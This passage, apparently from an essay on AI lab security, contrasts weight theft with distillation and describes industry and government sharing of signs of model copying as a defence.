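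A theft of weights would leave developers far less evidence than distillation does. Distillation takes many requests, all through a service that the developer runs and can log. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and the records might be split between an email provider, a sensor vendor, a cloud host and the lab, with none of them holding enough to recognise the theft.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The White House also planned to tell AI companies what it knew about foreign distillation attempts, Security Management reported. The same channels could carry the address of a server used in a break-in, or the false name of a job applicant. If one lab shared such a trace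 the day it was found, the others could search their own records before the attacker moved on.
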